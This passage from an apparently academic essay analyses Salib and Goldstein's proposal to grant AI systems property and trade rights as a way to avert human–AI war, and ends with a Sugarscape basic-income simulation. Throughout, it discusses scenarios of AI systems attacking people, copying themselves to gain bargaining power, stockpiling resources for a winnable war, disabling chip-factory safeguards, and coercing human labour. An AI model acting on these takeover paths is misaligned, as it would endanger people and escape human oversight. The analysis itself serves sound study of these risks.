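At 1,667 contracts, a party should attack if it even slightly doubts the other. Trade becomes risk-dominant only after 2,000 contracts. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to far exceed this level, and if they are right, the threshold hardly matters. But at the start, when the parties trust each other least, the trade they can confidently expect may also be small.

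Salib and Goldstein give a reason to let AI systems trade and own property early, while people could still dominate them. People would then be giving up something valuable, which more capable systems could later take as evidence that people intend to cooperate. An offer that people made only once they were afraid would be less convincing.

Since 2025, AI safety researchers have also proposed more limited deals, in which a developer offers an AI system resources in return for its cooperation. A developer could make such an offer without new laws. But as Salib and Goldstein point out, an owner is currently free to break its promises to an AI, so the system would have to rely on the developer's good faith or concern for its reputation. A developer that expects to make similar offers to later systems has some reason to keep its word, if those systems can find out whether it did.

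A deal of this kind also differs from a guaranteed minimum. In the running example, an AI with linear utility that expects 10 units from conflict would accept 11 units for its cooperation, whether or not 11 met its needs. A system with nothing useful to offer and no power to do harm would get no deal.

### What an AI system needs

Salib and Goldstein say that AI systems need computing power to pursue any of their goals. This makes computing power useful to them but does not establish a need threshold. A person who goes without food for a few months dies, while an AI system could remain in storage for years and resume where it stopped. If only the ability to resume eventually counts, its minimum might be little more than the cost of storing its data.

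But storage may not be enough. A system with a task to finish by a certain date would fail if it were switched off until then. One that cared about the distant future might accept a long wait, but not if it expected others to use up the resources it wanted. If a system's goals were changed, keeping it running might serve its original goals no better than deleting it. The threshold therefore depends on what the system is trying to achieve, much as Japan's need for oil depended on its war.

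Some goals have no threshold. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants to discover as many prime numbers as possible. There are infinitely many primes, so more computing power always helps. Such a system comes close to having linear utility, which seemed strange for a party that could starve.

Suppose an AI system whose goal has no limit is guaranteed 40 units, and a war would give it a 3 in 4 chance of winning all 60 units that survive the fighting. War is worth 45 units on average, so the system fights. The guarantee makes a desperate human opponent cautious, but it doesn't have that effect on an agent like this.

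The same system would be easier to deal with when it was weak, because it would not take the desperate gambles that a starving person might. Regardless of what the system needed, a stronger party could keep it at peace by offering slightly more than it expected to get from war, and would have to raise the offer whenever those expectations improved.

The developers of an AI system might have some influence over what it wants, whereas people cannot choose what their opponents need. A selfish developer would have good reason to build systems with modest goals that a small share could satisfy. That would do more to secure a guaranteed minimum than any bargaining rule. But Salib and Goldstein emphasise that nobody yet knows how to reliably give AI systems the goals people intend, and a developer that could do so would have less need of a peace agreement.

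### Counting copies

A rule that guarantees each party a minimum share must define who counts as a party. Humans take years to raise a child, but an AI system could copy itself almost at once.

Suppose that a person and an AI system each need 40 of the 100 units, and the system copies itself. If the copy has its own claim, the three of them need 120 units, which is more than are available. Moehler's guarantee then lapses, and under his 2010 version the parties return to the standard Nash division. If the copies bargain as one party and the AI side is the stronger one, it gets 70 units instead of 55, and the person is left with 30, which is less than they need. If the AI side were the weaker party, copying itself would reduce its share from 45 units to 30.

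Exaggerating one's needs would have the same effect, but an investigator could expose it, whereas the copies might really need what they claim. Limiting the guarantee to parties that existed at the time of the agreement could avoid this problem, but the limit would be hard to defend to anyone born later.

A more principled answer is to count decision-makers instead of copies. Salib and Goldstein suggest treating copies as a single actor if they have identical goals and can coordinate. Such a group may not treat the loss of one copy as a serious harm, as long as the others can continue its work. But the copies' information or goals may diverge, and someone would then have to decide when one party had become two. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to reproduce, because AI systems could soon outnumber humans many times over and upset the balance of power on which peace depends.

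### When one side is far stronger

Rights to trade and own property could help an AI system become more powerful. A system that had little chance against people today might use its earnings to prepare for a war it could win. Salib and Goldstein take this objection seriously, but reply that in their model, systems of roughly human ability would attack almost immediately if they had no rights, so granting the rights could at worst delay the conflict. This reply depends on the assumption that conflict would otherwise be nearly certain. If people and AI systems could have lived in peace anyway, the rights might create a new danger.

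They also propose attaching duties to the rights. For example, the law could forbid AI systems from increasing their own abilities without human oversight and require them to disclose how they use their computing power. A system that owns property can pay a fine and has something to lose, so penalties might deter it even if they would not deter a system facing deletion.

This suggests an argument for a starting-point minimum that does not depend on resentment. If a party's 40 units are guaranteed, a court cannot take them as a punishment. The weaker party therefore has nothing to lose through a fine under an outcome minimum of 60–40, but has 5 units to lose under a 55–45 division. The argument fails if a party forfeits its whole guarantee by breaking the peace, but total forfeiture is a crude punishment for small offences and leaves the offender desperate.

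Much stronger AI systems might have no reason to fear people. People would then be in the position of Hume's powerless creatures, and the argument from threats would give the AI systems no reason to leave them anything. Salib and Goldstein think trade could still protect people, because of comparative advantage. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour. She is still better off paying an accountant $300 to do it, because that half hour is worth $500 to her. An AI could likewise be better than people at everything and still hire them, if it had more valuable uses for its own resources.

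Whether this works depends on which resource the AI lacks. If it is short of specialised computer chips, people can work for it without using up any of what it values most. If it is short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy for itself and let them die. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this possibility, but hope that a very capable system would find new sources of energy and so remove the conflict.

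Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee that anyone earns enough to live on. Suppose a person needs 40 units to live, and an AI would have to spend 30 units' worth of its own resources to do the person's work itself. The AI will pay at most 30. At a wage of 20, both sides are better off than they would be without the trade, but the person still starves. Salib and Goldstein say that people could become immensely wealthy by trading with AI systems, but they acknowledge that this is not guaranteed. It would depend on prices, which comparative advantage alone does not determine.

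A stronger party may also take work without paying for it. Salib and Goldstein argue that war would kill the workers and destroy the goods that make trade worthwhile. But the conquered can survive conquest, as they do in Buchanan's slave contract. If an AI could force people to work as productively as they would for wages, the value of their labour would give it a reason to keep them alive but not to bargain with them.

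Salib and Goldstein compare people in this situation to the small cleaner fish that eat debris in the mouths of larger predators. The predator could eat the fish but benefits more from letting it work. The comparison is encouraging in that the fish is safe without being able to threaten anyone. But nothing guarantees the fish a meal, and it would presumably be in danger if the predator no longer needed cleaning.

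People could try to preserve some power to do harm instead. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might harm an AI much more than it would harm people. Under Moehler's rule, a weaker party gains the same advantage when it becomes better at destroying things. In the running example, the stronger party gains from guaranteeing 40 units only if it expects less than 60 from war, so people would have to be able to keep the AI's expected gains from war below that level. They would lose even this protection if an AI could disable the chip factories' defences or do without new chips.

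### A basic income among artificial agents

*A Case for Embedding Moral Reasoning in Artificial Agents Engaged in Conflict* (Kremer-Herman and Milkowski, 2025) uses a simulation to examine whether a basic income could prevent artificial agents from destroying one another. The agents are simple programs in the Sugarscape model. They move around a grid, collect sugar and spice, and die if they run out of either. They can also trade, lend, reproduce and kill members of other tribes.

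An agent can kill only a poorer agent, and the attack always succeeds. The killer then takes part of the victim's wealth, up to a fixed limit. Kremer-Herman and Milkowski varied this limit and the number of tribes, since more tribes mean more possible victims. Each simulation began with 250 agents and ran for 5,000 steps, or about fifty generations. They repeated each simulation from 200 different starting positions.

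They compared selfish agents without a basic income, selfish agents who each received 1 unit of sugar and 1 of spice at every step, and cooperative agents without a basic income. The cooperative agents followed a utilitarian rule, choosing whatever would produce the most happiness among those affected. The table shows how many of the 200 societies died out.

| Tribes | Limit on what a killer can take | Selfish agents, no income | Selfish agents with a basic income | Cooperative agents |
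|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 71 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 103 | 25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 157 | 117 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 177 | 151 | 0 |

The basic income prevented nearly all the extinctions when there were only three tribes and killing brought the smallest gain. It prevented only about a quarter of them when the limit rose from 2 to 3. Adding a fourth tribe had a smaller effect than raising the limit, which suggests that the agents fought mainly because of what they could gain.

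In the societies with four tribes and the lower limit, selfish agents lived roughly twice as long with the income, and it produced larger populations than cooperation did. But it did not prevent the early fighting, in which selfish agents killed one another at about the same high rate with or without it, while cooperative agents killed about half as often. The income therefore seems to have helped mainly by keeping survivors from starving and making it easier for them to reproduce.

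Kremer-Herman and Milkowski conclude that agents in a violent environment have to cooperate, and that a basic income cannot replace moral reasoning. The results support this for their agents, but they are a poor test of the contractarian argument. The income appears in the simulation without anyone paying for it, so no stronger party has to decide whether peace is worth the cost. The agents also cannot offer to stop fighting in return for the income.

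The rules of combat matter even more. Since an agent can attack only someone poorer, the most desperate agents are the least able to attack, and the rich are a danger to everyone else. This reverses Moehler's theory, where the stronger party fears what a needy one might do. Selfish agents in this model attack because robbery is profitable and carries no risk, and meeting the needs of the poor would not change that.
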